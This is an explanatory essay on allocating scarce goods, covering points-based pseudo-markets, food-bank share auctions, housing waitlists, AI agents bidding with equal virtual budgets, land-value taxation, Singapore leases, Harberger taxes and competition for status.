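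Suppose three artists want two studios, one on the seafront and one in a basement:

| | Seafront | Basement | No studio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Tom | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Ruth | 100 | 80 | 0 |

If they draw lots for who chooses first, everyone has a one-third chance of each outcome. On average, that is worth about 37 each to Priya and Tom, and 60 to Ruth.

Each of them now gets 100 points. The computer sets the price of the seafront studio at 200 points and the basement at 100, and half the price buys a half chance. Priya and Tom each buy a half chance of the seafront, worth 50 to each of them. Ruth buys the basement outright, worth 80 to her. All three do better than in the draw. If the seafront cost only 150, Priya and Tom would each buy a two-thirds chance. Those chances add up to more than one, so the computer would raise the price until they added up to exactly one.

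This allocation passes the envy test, since Priya values Ruth's basement at only 10 and Ruth values an even chance of the seafront at 50. But once Priya and Tom toss the coin, the loser will prefer the winner's studio.

Priya couldn't improve her chances by reporting 1,000 and 100 instead of 100 and 10. Only the ratios matter, because points show how much a person wants one option compared with the others. She could still try to influence the prices by misreporting the ratios, but in a large group one person's report barely changes the prices. Harvard's method for assigning students to houses in 1977 was much easier to manipulate. It gave places in each house to students who had listed that house first, and only then considered second choices. A student whose favourite was very popular could do better by listing a less popular house first, and administrators believed that many did.

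Schools often give some children priority, such as those who live nearby. He, Miralles and colleagues (2018), in *A Pseudo-Market Approach to Allocation with Priorities*, extend the method by letting the price in tokens depend on a child's priority.

### Timetables at a business school

When students need several courses that fit together, equal budgets can leave no prices that match demand to seats. Suppose two students with 100 points each both want the last seat in a seminar most. Both would buy it at any price up to 100, and neither could at a higher price. Budish (2011), in *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem*, solves this by making the budgets slightly unequal. If one student has 101 points, a price of 101 gives that student the seat. Budish proves that there are always prices that approximately match demand to the number of seats, even when the budgets are arbitrarily close.

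The Wharton School, which has about 1,700 students, uses this method to assign places in up to 350 courses a semester. *Course Match* (Budish, Cachon and colleagues, 2017) reports that the software finds the prices by solving billions of small optimisation problems. It also reports that students were more satisfied and thought the new system fairer.

Students still have to tell the software what they want. Budish and Kessler (2016), in *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*, tested how well students could do this before Wharton adopted the method. When students chose between pairs of timetables, they preferred the ones from the new system to those from the school's old points auction. But mistakes in reporting made the results noticeably worse, and students found it harder to say how much they preferred one course to another than to rank them.

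Honest reporting is also guaranteed to be a participant's best strategy only in very large markets. According to *Further progress on course allocation* (Budish, Gao, Othman, Rubinstein and Zhang, 2023), it may not be best in markets of realistic size, though beneficial lies were hard to find and the problem seems fixable.

### Food banks that bid with shares

Feeding America, a charity that distributes donated food to more than 200 regional food banks in the United States, has used points to allocate the food since 2005. The economist Canice Prendergast helped design the system. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) describes the queue that points replaced. Under the queue, the charity offered each truckload to the food bank that had received the least food relative to the number of poor people in its area. That food bank had four to six hours to reply, and a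 load it refused counted against it as if it had accepted.

The queue matched the weight of food to need very closely. A food bank with 1% more need received 1.01% more food. But the charity supplied only about a quarter of the food banks' food and didn't know what else they had. For example, it offered potatoes to the Idaho food bank, which already had a warehouse full of them.

Food banks now bid with a currency called shares, in sealed auctions held twice a day. The highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Every midnight the charity redistributes the shares spent that day, dividing them in proportion to need, so food banks in poorer areas have more to spend. Food banks can't exchange shares for money. Smaller ones can borrow shares without interest or join together to buy part of a truckload. Roughly 11% of winning bids from 2008 to 2011 used credit. Food banks can also bid below zero, in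 which case the charity pays them up to 2,000 shares to take a load nobody wants.

The charity learned from the prices how scarce each food was relative to what food banks needed. A pound of cereal cost as many shares as 49 pounds of fresh produce, because many food banks already got plenty of produce from local donors. Food banks with generous local donors spent their shares mostly on cereal and pasta and often left some unspent. This lowered prices for the other food banks, which received 66% more of the cheaper food and 10% more of the expensive food than under the queue.

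*The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2022) estimates that the change to auctions raised the value of the food by 21%, or $115 million a year, and saved another $16 million on transport. Small food banks received 72% more pounds per client than large ones. Donations also rose by over 100 million pounds. Food that food banks sold to one another accounts for about 12 million pounds a year, so most of the increase came from elsewhere, and the auctions may not have caused all of it.

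Altmann's *Choice by Design* uses individual bids from 2014 to 2017 to estimate that replacing the queue with auctions benefited food banks as much as 32.7% more food would have. About 88% of food banks were better off. Being able to bid more for the most useful loads accounts for 36% of the gain, and auctioning many loads at once accounts for another 48%. Under the old queue, a food bank had to accept or refuse each load without knowing what would come next, so it accepted food that others needed more. A charity that used points but auctioned its loads one at a time could therefore lose much of the benefit.

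The auctions were still running in November 2025, according to Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025). Prendergast thinks they work partly because over a million pounds of food arrive every day and the bidders are permanent organisations. A food bank that loses an auction can save its shares for the next day, but a family that needs one home this month has much less use for leftover points.

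### When equal points waste the good

Food banks can move their shares between cereal and produce. If points buy only one kind of thing, nobody has a reason to save them, so each person gets the same share of the good as of the points. Song studies this case and proves that equal points produce the highest total welfare only if everyone wants the good equally. Otherwise the welfare loss is:

loss = D × Σ θᵢ ln(N θᵢ)

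N is the number of people, D is the total strength of their desires, θᵢ (theta) is person i's share of D, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ means adding up over everyone.

Suppose two neighbours share a field, and equal points give each of them half. The last column of the table gives the loss from this split as the amount of the field they could give up and still have the same total welfare, if they divided the rest in the best way.

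| Shares of desire | Best division of the field | Loss from equal points, as land |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% | 0% |
| 60% and 40% | 60% and 40% | 2% |
| 75% and 25% | 75% and 25% | 12% |
| 90% and 10% | 90% and 10% | 31% |

Equal budgets do little harm unless some people want the good much more than others. Giving those people more points would lead bidders to exaggerate how much they want it, as Song points out. Feeding America avoids this by basing budgets on poverty figures it can get without asking the bidders.

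Dworkin wouldn't count all of this as a loss, because he holds that expensive tastes give a person no claim to a larger share. If one neighbour simply likes gardening more, equal halves are therefore fair. If that neighbour needs the field to feed a large family, the case for a larger share is much stronger. Song's formula doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

Song also compares equal points with an ordinary market in a simulation of 500 people. Points work better unless people with low incomes own much of the land. The market does better only when the correlation between land ownership and income is below about −0.36, so points work better even when the two are unrelated. This threshold depends on the values Song chose for the simulation.

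### Waiting as a price

Queues waste the time people spend in them, whereas the money a winner pays in an auction goes to the seller. If 200 people each stand outside a box office for five hours, they use up 1,000 hours that benefit no one. A queue can still resemble an equal budget, because everyone has the same 24 hours a day and nobody can inherit more. A waiting list for flats wastes much less, because applicants carry on with their lives and other tenants live in the flats in the meantime.

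Applicants for public housing in Cambridge, Massachusetts, can choose which buildings to wait for. The economist Daniel Waldinger used their choices to estimate what the homes were worth to them. Someone who waits an extra year for a particular building gives up at least a year of subsidised rent to live there. Waldinger explains in *Spotlight* that applicants were more likely to choose a building when its wait was unusually short, just as shoppers buy more of an item on sale.

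Waldinger (2019), in *Targeting In-Kind Transfers Through Market Design*, simulated what would happen if Cambridge copied Miami, which offers people the first available flat and takes them off the list if they refuse. Tenants' average income would fall from $18,252 to $16,903, because the half or so of applicants who would accept any building tend to have the lowest incomes, while people with better alternatives would refuse and drop out. But only 8% of tenants would live in their first-choice building, compared with 52% when they can choose, and the benefit per flat would fall by more than 30%.

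Cambridge could help poorer applicants at a much lower cost by moving them up the list and still letting them choose. Waldinger finds that removing choice as well is best only if society is very strongly averse to inequality. Los Angeles gives priority to higher-income applicants and offers no choice. However much weight society put on the poor, some other rule would be better in Cambridge than this one. These results assume that people wouldn't reduce their incomes to move up the list.

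Arnosti and Shi, in *Design of Lotteries and Waitlists for Affordable Housing Allocation*, show that the same conflict arises in many other systems. They prove that a separate lottery for each building has the same results as a waiting list that removes people who refuse an offer. In both, people accept almost anything because they may not get another chance. If each person keeps one lottery number for all buildings, those with good numbers can wait for a home that suits them. This produces better matches but does less to favour the neediest, who would enter more of the separate lotteries than anyone else. When the burden of taking part is negligible, this single-number lottery has the same results as artificial currency.

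Arnosti and Shi find that if a few applicants are in desperate circumstances, it is nearly optimal to make applying so burdensome that only they apply. If the neediest are not much worse off than other applicants, it is better to focus on good matches.

### When time is cheap or machines can wait

Suppose a free concert ticket is worth £60 to the people competing for it. They will queue for about three hours if an hour is worth £20 to them. If AI takes over much of their work and an hour is worth only £5, they will queue for up to 12 hours. Each person still gives up £60 worth of time, but spends four times as long in the queue.

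People who still had jobs or were looking after children couldn't spare 12 hours to queue, so most of the tickets would go to people with nothing else to do. A city might welcome this if it wanted to compensate people who had lost their jobs. But getting a ticket would then depend less on how much someone wanted it and more on how much free time they had.

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users, could make online queues worse at reaching the people with the greatest need. An agent can watch a booking page all night and fill in forms with almost no effort from its owner. Arnosti and Shi rely on the effort of applying to reach the neediest, because it discourages people who don't care much. In their model, when taking part requires no effort, even a waiting list that lets people refuse offers has the same results as a common lottery. If an online queue serves whoever clicks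 first, it favors the people with the fastest agents.

AI agents weaken queues that ration by effort much more than waiting lists that ration by delay, because an agent can make the effort for someone but can't go without a flat for a year on their behalf. Organisers could require applicants to turn up in person, but this would bring back the wasted hours and shut out people who can't travel.

### Equal budgets for AI agents

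*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from Google DeepMind, suggests giving every user the same amount of a virtual currency, which the user's AI agent would use to bid for shared resources such as computing power, private datasets and priority for urgent tasks. This resembles the credits that some research computing centres give to scientists, except that software would do the bidding. Tomašev and colleagues want the result to pass Dworkin's envy test, so that no user would prefer another's purchases and unspent currency to their own. They acknowledge that stronger agents may bid better or get more out of what they buy, and that some people have no agent or don't want one.

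The effect of bidding skill depends on the auction. Suppose many computing slots are for sale, each user has 100 tokens, and any bid above 30 wins. If winners pay what they bid, a strong agent that predicts this can bid 31 and buy three slots, while a weaker agent that bids 50 can buy only two. If all winners pay the highest losing bid, 30, both can buy three. With many bidders, a uniform price removes most of the advantage. A system like Wharton's would go further by doing the buying itself, so that agents only had to report what their users wanted. But a strong agent might find profitable ways to lie in those reports, even though researchers struggled to find any.

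A better price rule can't stop a stronger agent from getting more out of what it buys. Suppose two users each buy 50 hours of computing, and one user's agent does in an hour what the other's does in three. The allocation passes the envy test because their purchases are identical. The second user would much rather have the first user's agent, but the test doesn't cover that preference because Tomašev and colleagues would auction the shared resources, not the agents.

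Under Dworkin's insurance scheme, people with weaker agents would probably receive extra tokens as compensation. But some people would then register a weak agent to collect the tokens and use a stronger one for their work. Giving everyone the same agent for the auction would equalise the bidding, but people with stronger agents could still do more with the computing they bought.

People without agents also lose out to those who have them. Suppose 100 users have equal token budgets to bid on 1,000 hours of computing. If all of them spend their tokens, each gets 10 hours. If 20 of them have no agents and never bid, the price falls and the other 80 get 12.5 hours each. Unspent budgets had the same effect at Feeding America, but the food banks that left shares unspent already had plenty of food, whereas people without agents may well be poorer than the rest.

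People who find bidding hard could sell their tokens, but richer users would then buy them and the budgets would no longer be equal. Tomašev and colleagues consider letting people exchange agent currency for ordinary money under regulation, which would carry the same risk. A public service could instead bid for anyone who asked. Feeding America offered to do this for its food banks, which used the service only while a director was on holiday. But the food banks had staff who could learn to bid. A person who has never used an AI agent may need the service much more, and would have to trust that its bids reflected what they want.

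Equal budgets also give people a reason to open extra accounts, since someone with ten accounts would have ten budgets. Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring proof that each account belongs to a different human being. One existing method has verified people vouch for others, and another scans the iris. Either would protect the budgets better than requiring an email address, but anyone who refused the scan or knew nobody in the network would get no budget.

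## Taxing, leasing and sharing land

A lottery or a points auction can decide who gets a plot of land today, but the plot will earn rent for as long as anyone wants to be there. A government that gives land away also gives up that income. It could instead tax the rent, or keep the land and lease it out.

### Where location rent comes from

David Ricardo explained rent in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817) by comparing fields of different quality. The worst field in use earns just enough to cover the seed and the work, so nobody will pay rent for it. A better field yields more for the same work, and farmers competing for it will offer the landowner the whole difference as rent.

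Location works in the same way. Suppose a coffee stall beside a station makes £10,000 a year more than an identical stall at the edge of town, where pitches are free. Stallholders will bid the rent of the station pitch up to £10,000 a year, although its owner does nothing to bring in the passengers. ITEP's *The Promise and Pitfalls of Land Value Taxes* (2026) points out that most increases in land value come from public investment and what the neighbours do.

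Henry George concluded in *Progress and Poverty* (1879) that landowners take much of the gain from progress. *Does Georgism Work?* (Doucet, 2026) illustrates the argument with a city where software engineers bid up rents until teachers can't afford to live there. Nurseries then charge parents more to cover rent and their staff's wages, and landlords end up with most of the increase. In Song's model, progress has this effect only if people don't spend their gains on automated goods. George wanted a tax on land to replace all other taxes.

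### Land and permission to build

Part of the price of land comes from limits on building, rather than from a shortage of land. Suppose a flat in a city sells for £500,000, and adding one more to the top of a new block would cost £250,000. Builders would profit from adding it, so if they don't, the most likely reason is that planning rules forbid it. The £250,000 gap is the value of permission to build. If the city allowed enough extra floors, competition between builders would shrink the gap.

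The hope of getting permission to build can raise the price of a field. If a field is worth £20,000 for farming and £1 million with permission, a 5% chance of getting it raises the field's value to about £69,000. Neidle (2026), in *What would a land value tax actually do?*, gives this hope as one reason many English farmers earn only about 1% a year on the value of their land.

Planning rules also protect parks, flood plains and quiet streets, so removing them all would destroy some of what makes a place valuable. But a tax can't replace permission to build. Taxing a plot that has permission for one house shares the rent with the public, but the plot still houses only one family. Permission for 40 flats would let it house 40 families, and would make the landowner rich unless the city taxed the gain.

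### How a land-value tax works

A buyer of land pays for the income it will bring. If a site earns a rent of R a year, the interest rate is r, and the government takes a share t of the rent, the price is:

price = R(1 − t) ÷ r

If a site rents for £10,000 a year and the interest rate is 5%, it sells for £200,000 without a tax, because £200,000 in the bank would also earn £10,000 a year. If the government takes 80% of the rent, the owner keeps £2,000 a year and the price falls to £40,000. The buyer then gives up £2,000 a year in interest and pays £8,000 in tax, so using the site still costs £10,000 a year. The tax does help people who have a good income but few savings, because they need far less money to buy the site.

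A landlord can't pass a land value tax on by raising the rent, because tenants were already paying as much as the site was worth to them. Leaving the site empty doesn't avoid the tax, and the tax doesn't reduce the supply of land. A tax on buildings, however, can discourage construction. If an extra floor would cost £8,000 a year and earn £10,000, a 30% tax on its earnings would leave the owner only £7,000, so it wouldn't be worth building.

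Most land taxes charge a yearly percentage, s, of the site's price. The price then becomes R ÷ (r + s), where R is the yearly rent before tax and r is the interest rate. With interest at 5%, taking 80% of the rent is equivalent to charging 20% of the price each year. Neidle estimates that a 1.28% tax on residential land could replace England's council tax, a local tax on homes, and stamp duty, a tax on buying them. At the same interest rate, that tax would take about a fifth of the rent.

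George wanted to tax away all of the rent, which would leave no room for error. If an assessor overestimates the site's £10,000 annual rent at £12,500, an 80% tax takes the full £10,000. A 100% tax would take £12,500, which is £2,500 a year more than the site earns, and the owner would do best to abandon it.

### Two studies of the same Danish reform

If buyers pay less for taxed land, the people who own it when the government announces the tax bear all of the cost. The owner of the £200,000 site loses £160,000 that day. Denmark provided a test in 2007, when it merged 270 municipalities into 98. Each of the old municipalities had set its own land tax rate, and those that merged had to agree on a single rate, so some homeowners' taxes rose and others' fell for reasons unrelated to their homes.

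Høj, Rahbek Jørgensen and Schou (2017), in *Land Taxes and Housing Prices*, compared 211,209 Danish house sales from 2001 to 2008 and found that an extra annual tax of 0.1% of a home's value had lowered its price by about 4.3% by 2007. A buyer who expected to pay the tax forever would offer about 4.3% less if they discounted future payments by 2.3% a year. That rate is close to long-term Danish interest rates at the time, so Høj and colleagues concluded that prices had fallen by the full value of the future tax.

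Nielsson, Wroblewski and Yding (2024), in *The Incidence and Efficiency of Land Value Taxation*, studied the same reform and found no effect on prices. They compared neighbouring municipalities up to 2019 and tracked homes that sold more than once. Their estimate rules out a full price response unless buyers discounted the future by more than 8% a year, whereas other housing studies suggest rates of 2% to 5%.

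Nielsson and colleagues think rent control may be the reason. Under the most common Danish rules, a landlord who can't charge the market rent may still pass a tax increase on to the tenant. The landlord's income then stays the same, so the price of the land does too. But the researchers had no direct data on rents, and rent control doesn't explain why a family buying a house to live in would ignore the tax.

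Their study covers more years, and neighbouring towns are less likely to have had different housing booms. The estimate by Høj and colleagues also fell by almost half in 2008, which they attribute to new land valuations and the financial crisis. Nielsson and colleagues found no change in how many homes people built or how quickly they built on empty plots. So the evidence that a land tax doesn't discourage building is stronger than the evidence that current owners pay all of it. The evidence also counts against George's hope that the tax alone would get empty land built on.

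### Valuation, transition and politics

Assessors usually have to work out the value of land under a building from the price of both. If a house sells for £300,000 and would cost £220,000 to rebuild, the land is worth £80,000. But if the estimated rebuilding cost is 10% too high, the land is valued at only £58,000, an error of more than a quarter. Neidle estimates that running an English land tax would cost £300 million to £1 billion a year, compared with £300 million for council tax. Sir John Gieve, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, expects preparation to take three to five years, according to *Land value tax could take five years to implement, says BoE* (Loc, 2026).

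Neidle considers the sudden changes in tax bills and house prices a bigger problem. In his rough model, at least 63% of people would pay less. The yearly bill for two teachers with a £520,000 home in Islington, London, would rise from £2,000 to £5,600, while the bill for a couple in a £200,000 house in Blackpool, in the north of England, would fall from £2,100 to £459. Separate regional rates would protect Londoners but require a 3.4% rate in the North East, where owners of the most expensive houses in Newcastle would owe about £84,500 a year on average.

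Neidle suggests crediting people for stamp duty they paid recently and letting them postpone part of the tax until they sell or die. These two concessions raise the rate from 1.28% to 1.46%. He also suggests phasing the tax in over ten years, so the teachers would pay only £360 more in the first year. Phasing in reduces the early bills much more than it reduces the loss in value. If an 80% tax on the £10,000 site rose in ten equal steps, a buyer who looked ahead would still offer about £130,000 less on the day of the announcement, compared with £160,000 less if the full tax applied immediately.

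Landowners who lose a lot have a strong reason to campaign against the tax, while the gains are spread thinly over everyone else. The Australian state of Victoria is reversing a recent land-tax reform, which will free about 250,000 people from the tax, according to Fahey's *Land tax retreat is a betrayal of working Victorians* (2026), published by a group that campaigns for such taxes. Support is growing elsewhere. Virginia and Kentucky passed laws in April 2026 that let some cities tax land more heavily than buildings, as Pennsylvania already did. In November, a party that wants a land tax and an equal payment to every citizen entered New Zealand's parliament, according to Hoskins's *Opportunity for Land Value Tax in New Zealand* (2026). The German state of Baden-Württemberg has had a new land tax since 2025, though Doucet, who campaigns for the idea, notes that its rate is quite low.

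### Taxing fixed things when wages shrink

Most rich countries rely heavily on taxing wages, which would bring in little if machines did nearly all the work. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, ask what governments should tax in that case. In their model, output depends on machines, K, and on things nobody can make more of, F, such as land:

output = A × K^γ × F^(1 − γ)

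Taxing the ordinary return on machines discourages people from building them, but taxing income from land doesn't reduce the amount of land, because the land exists anyway.

A consumption tax reaches both groups of owners when they spend. Korinek and Lockwood show that a consumption tax at rate c has the same effect as a one-off tax on existing machines plus a permanent tax of c ÷ (1 + c) on income from fixed things. For example, a 100% consumption tax, which doubles shop prices, takes half of all land rent in real terms. A government that could raise its consumption tax without limit wouldn't need a land tax as well.

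In practice people evade consumption taxes, or avoid them by making things at home. When this limits the consumption tax, the best tax on fixed things satisfies:

Cov(u′(c), f) = 0

Here u′(c) is the benefit a person gets from one more pound of spending, and f is how much land and other things in fixed supply that person owns. The covariance, Cov, is negative when people who own more land tend to benefit less from another pound, as they do when landowners are rich. The government should then raise the tax and share the revenue until the covariance is zero. If landowners also own most of the machines, they may still be richer than others after losing all their rent, in which case even a 100% tax will not be enough.

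The same reasoning can justify a low tax where many landowners are poor. Schwerhoff, Edenhofer and Fleurbaey (2022), in *Equity and Efficiency Effects of Land Value Taxation*, find that a government concerned only with efficiency should tax land value fully, but one that also cares about distribution may do better with a lower tax, depending on which households own the land.

It is unclear how much such a tax would raise. If fixed things earned 20% of national income, an 80% tax on those earnings would raise 16% of national income, while American governments now collect about 25% of output in tax. The share of income going to fixed things stays constant in Korinek and Lockwood's formula however many machines people build, but it can rise or fall a great deal in Song's model.

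Governments would also have to tell fixed things from things that are only scarce for now. Korinek and Lockwood list radio frequencies, satellite orbits, rare-earth deposits and unique datasets among the things that might be fixed. But high rare-earth prices encourage companies to look for more deposits. AI chips can seem fixed during a shortage, and a heavy tax on their owners would leave the world with fewer chips later. If a government can't separate the income earned by fixed things and by machines, and has to tax both at one rate, the best rate is higher than it would be for machines alone, because part of the tax falls on things that would exist anyway.

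### Leases and public flats in Singapore

A government can also keep the land and sell the right to use it for a number of years. Singapore's Housing and Development Board (HDB), for example, builds flats and sells them on 99-year leases, usually below the market price and by ballot. In 2025 these flats housed 77.2% of resident households, according to Global Property Guide's *Singapore's Residential Property Market Analysis 2026* (2026). Only citizens and some permanent residents may buy them, and owners must normally wait five years before reselling.

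The length of a lease determines how much of the rent the public receives, and when. Høj and colleagues cite research on British and Singaporean leases which found that buyers discount income a century away at about 2.6% a year. At that rate, a 99-year lease is worth 92% of permanent ownership, so a government that sells one at the market price receives most of the land's expected value at once. But if AI made the location far more valuable ten years later, the leaseholder would collect the extra rent for the next 89 years. A yearly land tax, or a ground rent that the government reviewed every few years, would collect that extra rent for the public.

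Leases also lose value as they run down. With 40 years left, the lease would be worth about 64% of permanent ownership, and its owner would have little reason to install a new roof that would outlast it. If leaseholders outnumbered everyone else, they would probably press the government to extend their leases cheaply.

Singapore sells leases below the market price, so some of the land's value goes to the people who win the ballots. In the second quarter of 2026, buyers paid at least S$1 million for 491 of the 6,396 HDB flats resold, or about 1 in 13. A seller who bought one of these flats cheaply from the HDB makes a large profit that an unlucky applicant doesn't. Since 2021, the HDB has tried to limit these gains by making buyers of new flats in the most popular areas wait ten years to resell and pay back part of the subsidy when they do. The system lets most households own their homes,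 but the best locations go first to ballot winners and later to whoever can pay the resale price.

### Naming your own price

In *Property Is Only Another Name for Monopoly* (2017), the legal scholar Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl argue that ordinary ownership gives owners too much power to hold out for a high price. They propose that every owner declare a price, pay a yearly tax based on it, and sell to anyone who offers that much. An owner who sets the price too high pays more tax, but setting it too low risks losing the property. The economist Arnold Harberger had suggested the scheme in 1965 as a way to raise revenue. Taiwan tried a version in which only the government could force a sale.

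Suppose a flat is worth £220,000 to its owner. Each year there is a 10% chance that a buyer turns up, who is equally likely to value it at any amount from £100,000 to £300,000. Looking one year ahead, the owner does best as follows:

| Yearly tax | Price the owner declares | Yearly chance of a sale |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | £260,000 | 2% |
| 2.5% | £235,000 | 3.25% |
| 4% | £220,000 | 4% |
| 6% | £200,000 | 5% |

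With no tax, the owner asks for £40,000 too much and turns away buyers who value the flat more than the owner does. At 4%, the owner declares the flat's true value. At 6%, the flat can go to someone who values it less than the owner. Weyl and Zhang (2016) prove in *Ownership of the Means of Production* that owners declare honestly when the tax rate equals the chance of a sale, as it does here at 4%. At that rate, the extra tax on a higher declared price cancels the extra money the owner expects from a sale, so exaggerating gains nothing.

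Unlike a tax on land alone, this tax also falls on improvements. Suppose a new kitchen would cost £15,000 and provide benefits worth £1,000 a year forever. At 5% interest, those benefits are worth £20,000, so the owner should install it. If the owner must also pay 2.5% of the kitchen's value in tax every year, it is worth only £1,000 ÷ 0.075, or about £13,300. That is less than it costs, so the owner won't install it.

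The best rate is therefore lower than the rate that makes owners honest. Weyl and Zhang suggest about half the rate at which similar things now change hands. In their simulations this was about 2.5% a year, and it raised the value people got from the assets by about 4%. Posner and Weyl suggested 5% to 10% for most assets, so the best rate depends heavily on assumptions about how often things should change hands and how much owners invest in them.

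*Depreciating Licenses* (Weyl and Zhang, 2021), a later version of the proposal, replaces the declared price with regular auctions. Each year the owner loses, say, 10% of the licence and has to outbid everyone else to get it back. If the highest rival bid is £200,000, an owner who bids more keeps the licence and pays £20,000. An owner who is outbid gets 90% of the sale price, and the government gets the rest. A loss of 0% a year would be permanent ownership, and 100% would be a one-year lease. Weyl and Zhang prove that the best rate always lies between the two, because a small increase from 0% does little harm to the incentive to invest but brings an immediate gain by moving licences to better users.

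They propose this for things like fishing rights and radio frequencies. Homes are much harder, because moving is costly and families get attached to where they live. A reviewer at the economics website Econlib called the plan to make homeowners sell "absolutely horrific". The owner of the £220,000 flat could deter buyers by declaring £440,000, but at 2.5% would pay an extra £5,500 a year in tax, which a rich family could afford much more easily than a poor one. Rallo (2018), in *Property is only another name for decentralized creation of knowledge*, also objects that the tax discourages people from finding out what their property is worth. For example, a landowner who paid a geologist to look for copper and found some would owe more tax, or risk losing the land to a rival who heard the news.

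### Who gets the front row

Suppose a town of 100 households has ten seafront sites that each rent for £10,000 a year. An 80% tax on that rent raises £80,000, enough to pay every household £800. The same ten households will probably still live by the sea, since the sites still cost £10,000 to use and £800 is too little to change who can afford them. The other 90 households are better off but still don't live by the sea. If people want the seafront partly because it is exclusive, they will compete for it just as hard as before.

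Giving out the ten sites by ballot would let poorer households live there, but it would still leave 90 households without a site. Forced sales would make the sites change hands more often and might make them even more likely to go to the rich. Building upwards is the only method here that puts more people on the seafront. Ten towers with ten flats each would give everyone a sea view, but anyone who had paid for exclusivity would lose it.

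### If good locations become less scarce

All of these schemes would matter less if AI made good locations easier to replace. Part of the rent in a city centre pays for shorter journeys. If living closer to work saves an hour a day, 220 days a year, and people value the hour at £15, they will pay up to £3,300 a year more for the closer home. If they could sleep or watch films in a self-driving car, they might pay only £5 to avoid the hour, or £1,100 a year. With interest at 5%, the difference in price between the two homes would fall from £66,000 to £22,000. Faster transport would also increase the supply of good locations, because doubling the speed of travel in every direction quadruples the area within half an hour of the centre. Congestion would cancel some of these gains if easier travel put more cars on the road.

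People who never had to travel to work could live anywhere, which would lower rents near offices. Many might then choose the same beaches and mountain towns. So far, people with new AI wealth have crowded into the places where the industry is, and Doucet cites reports that they are bidding up home prices in San Francisco and Seoul.

Cheaper construction lowers home prices only where the rules let people build more. If robots cut the cost of building an extra flat from £250,000 to £100,000 and the city allowed more floors, builders would add them and prices would fall. If the city allowed no more homes, buyers would compete for the same number of flats and still pay £500,000 for each. The £150,000 saved on every new flat would go to the landowner.

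A land tax would adjust to either outcome if assessors kept their valuations up to date. If the rent on the £10,000 site fell to £4,000, an 80% tax would fall from £8,000 to £3,200. A government that had promised its citizens a fixed payment from the tax would have to cover the shortfall from other sources.

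## Status and the race for rank

People who want a seafront home for its exclusivity are competing for rank as well as a view. Competition for rank can use up money, time and materials that would have been useful elsewhere.

### A race between two households

Suppose two neighbouring households each want to be the more admired. Top rank is worth 30 to a household that holds it alone, and a tie is worth 15 to each. Either household can display its success, say with a showy car, at a cost of 10. The payoff to each household is:

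| | The other displays | The other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Display | 15 − 10 = 5 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
| Hold back | 0 | 15 |

Each household does better by displaying, whatever the other does. So both display and end with 5 each, when they would have had 15 each if both had held back. Together they have spent 20 on cars without changing their ranks. Neither has a reason to stop alone, because a household that gave up its car would fall from 5 to 0.

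Cheaper production would help if the race ended with one car each. If cars cost 2 instead of 10, both households would end with 13. But if the top rank goes to whoever spends most, a household that expects its neighbour to spend 12 will spend 13. Economists call this an *all-pay auction*, because the loser pays too. In equilibrium each household picks an amount at random between 0 and 30. Each spends 15 on average, so together they spend everything the rank is worth. The cost of making cars doesn't affect this result, so if AI halved it, the households would spend just as much and get twice as much for their money.

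### Richer and more equal societies

Hopkins and Kornienko (2004), in *Running to Keep in the Same Place*, used methods from auction theory to study this race in a society where people have different incomes. In their model, each person divides their income between a display good and everything else, and cares about their rank in display. Richer people display more, so everyone ends up with the same rank in display as in income, but spends more on display than they would if nobody cared about rank.

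In a richer society, almost everyone spends more on display, and people at each income level are worse off than people with the same income in a poorer society. Take a nurse who earns £35,000 in a town where 40% of people earn less. If other people's pay rises until only 25% earn less, the nurse falls in rank and has to spend more to keep even the lower rank. A nurse whose pay rose along with everyone else's could still be better off.

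Hopkins and Kornienko also found that a poor household on the same income is worse off in a more equal society. Suppose incomes range evenly from £20,000 to £60,000 in one town and from £30,000 to £50,000 in another. A household on £32,000 is ahead of 30% of the first town but only 10% of the second. Competition is also fiercer in the second town, because incomes are closer together. An extra £1,000 of income moves a household past 2.5% of people in the first town and 5% in the second, and extra display also moves it past more people in the second. A family whose income rose from £22,000 to £32,000 because the town became more equal might still gain overall.

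### Caring about distance instead of rank

People may care how far behind they are as well as how many people are ahead. Hopkins (2021), in *Cardinal Sins?*, replaced rank with a measure of distance:

status = −αD − βA

D is how far a person's display falls short of other people's, averaged over the whole population, with anyone who displays less counted as zero. A is the person's average lead, calculated the same way. α is how much people dislike being behind. β is negative if they enjoy being ahead and positive if being ahead makes them uncomfortable.

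If α is 1 and β is −1, status is a person's own display minus the average. In Hopkins's worked case, people who didn't compare themselves with others would spend half their income on visible things. People who do compare spend half their income plus a sixth of the average income. If the average income is £60,000, a household with that income spends £40,000 on visible things instead of £30,000, and its status is average. If the rich get richer and raise the average to £72,000 while the household's income stays the same, it spends £42,000 and has £18,000 left for everything else. If its income had also risen to £72,000, it would have had £24,000 left. In this example, a household gains from growth only if its income rises by more than a third as much as the average.

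Greater inequality, with average income unchanged, can then help the poor or harm them:

| What people care about | Effect of greater inequality |
|---|---|
| Rank | The race slows and the poor are better off |
| Only how far ahead they are of people below | The poor display more but are better off |
| Distance from the average | None |
| Only how far behind they are of people above | People are worse off at most income levels, perhaps all |

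The choice of measure matters if AI mainly enriches a small group of owners. In the 2004 rank model, higher incomes at the top don't affect anyone below, because each person only tries to stay ahead of those just below them. In Hopkins's later model, if people dislike being behind and don't mind being ahead, higher incomes at the top lead everybody to display more. Everyone except the very rich is then worse off, including some people whose incomes rose. Hopkins points to field studies in which the spending of the rich affected everyone else's spending, which the rank model can't explain.

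### Evidence that people care about position

Sara Solnick and David Hemenway surveyed 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health for *Is More Always Better?* (1998). They asked people to choose between earning $50,000 where others earn $25,000 and earning $100,000 where others earn $200,000, with prices the same in both cases. About half chose the lower income. People cared most about their relative position in attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least in holiday time. The choices were hypothetical, though, and some people may have reasoned that a high relative income would get them a better house.

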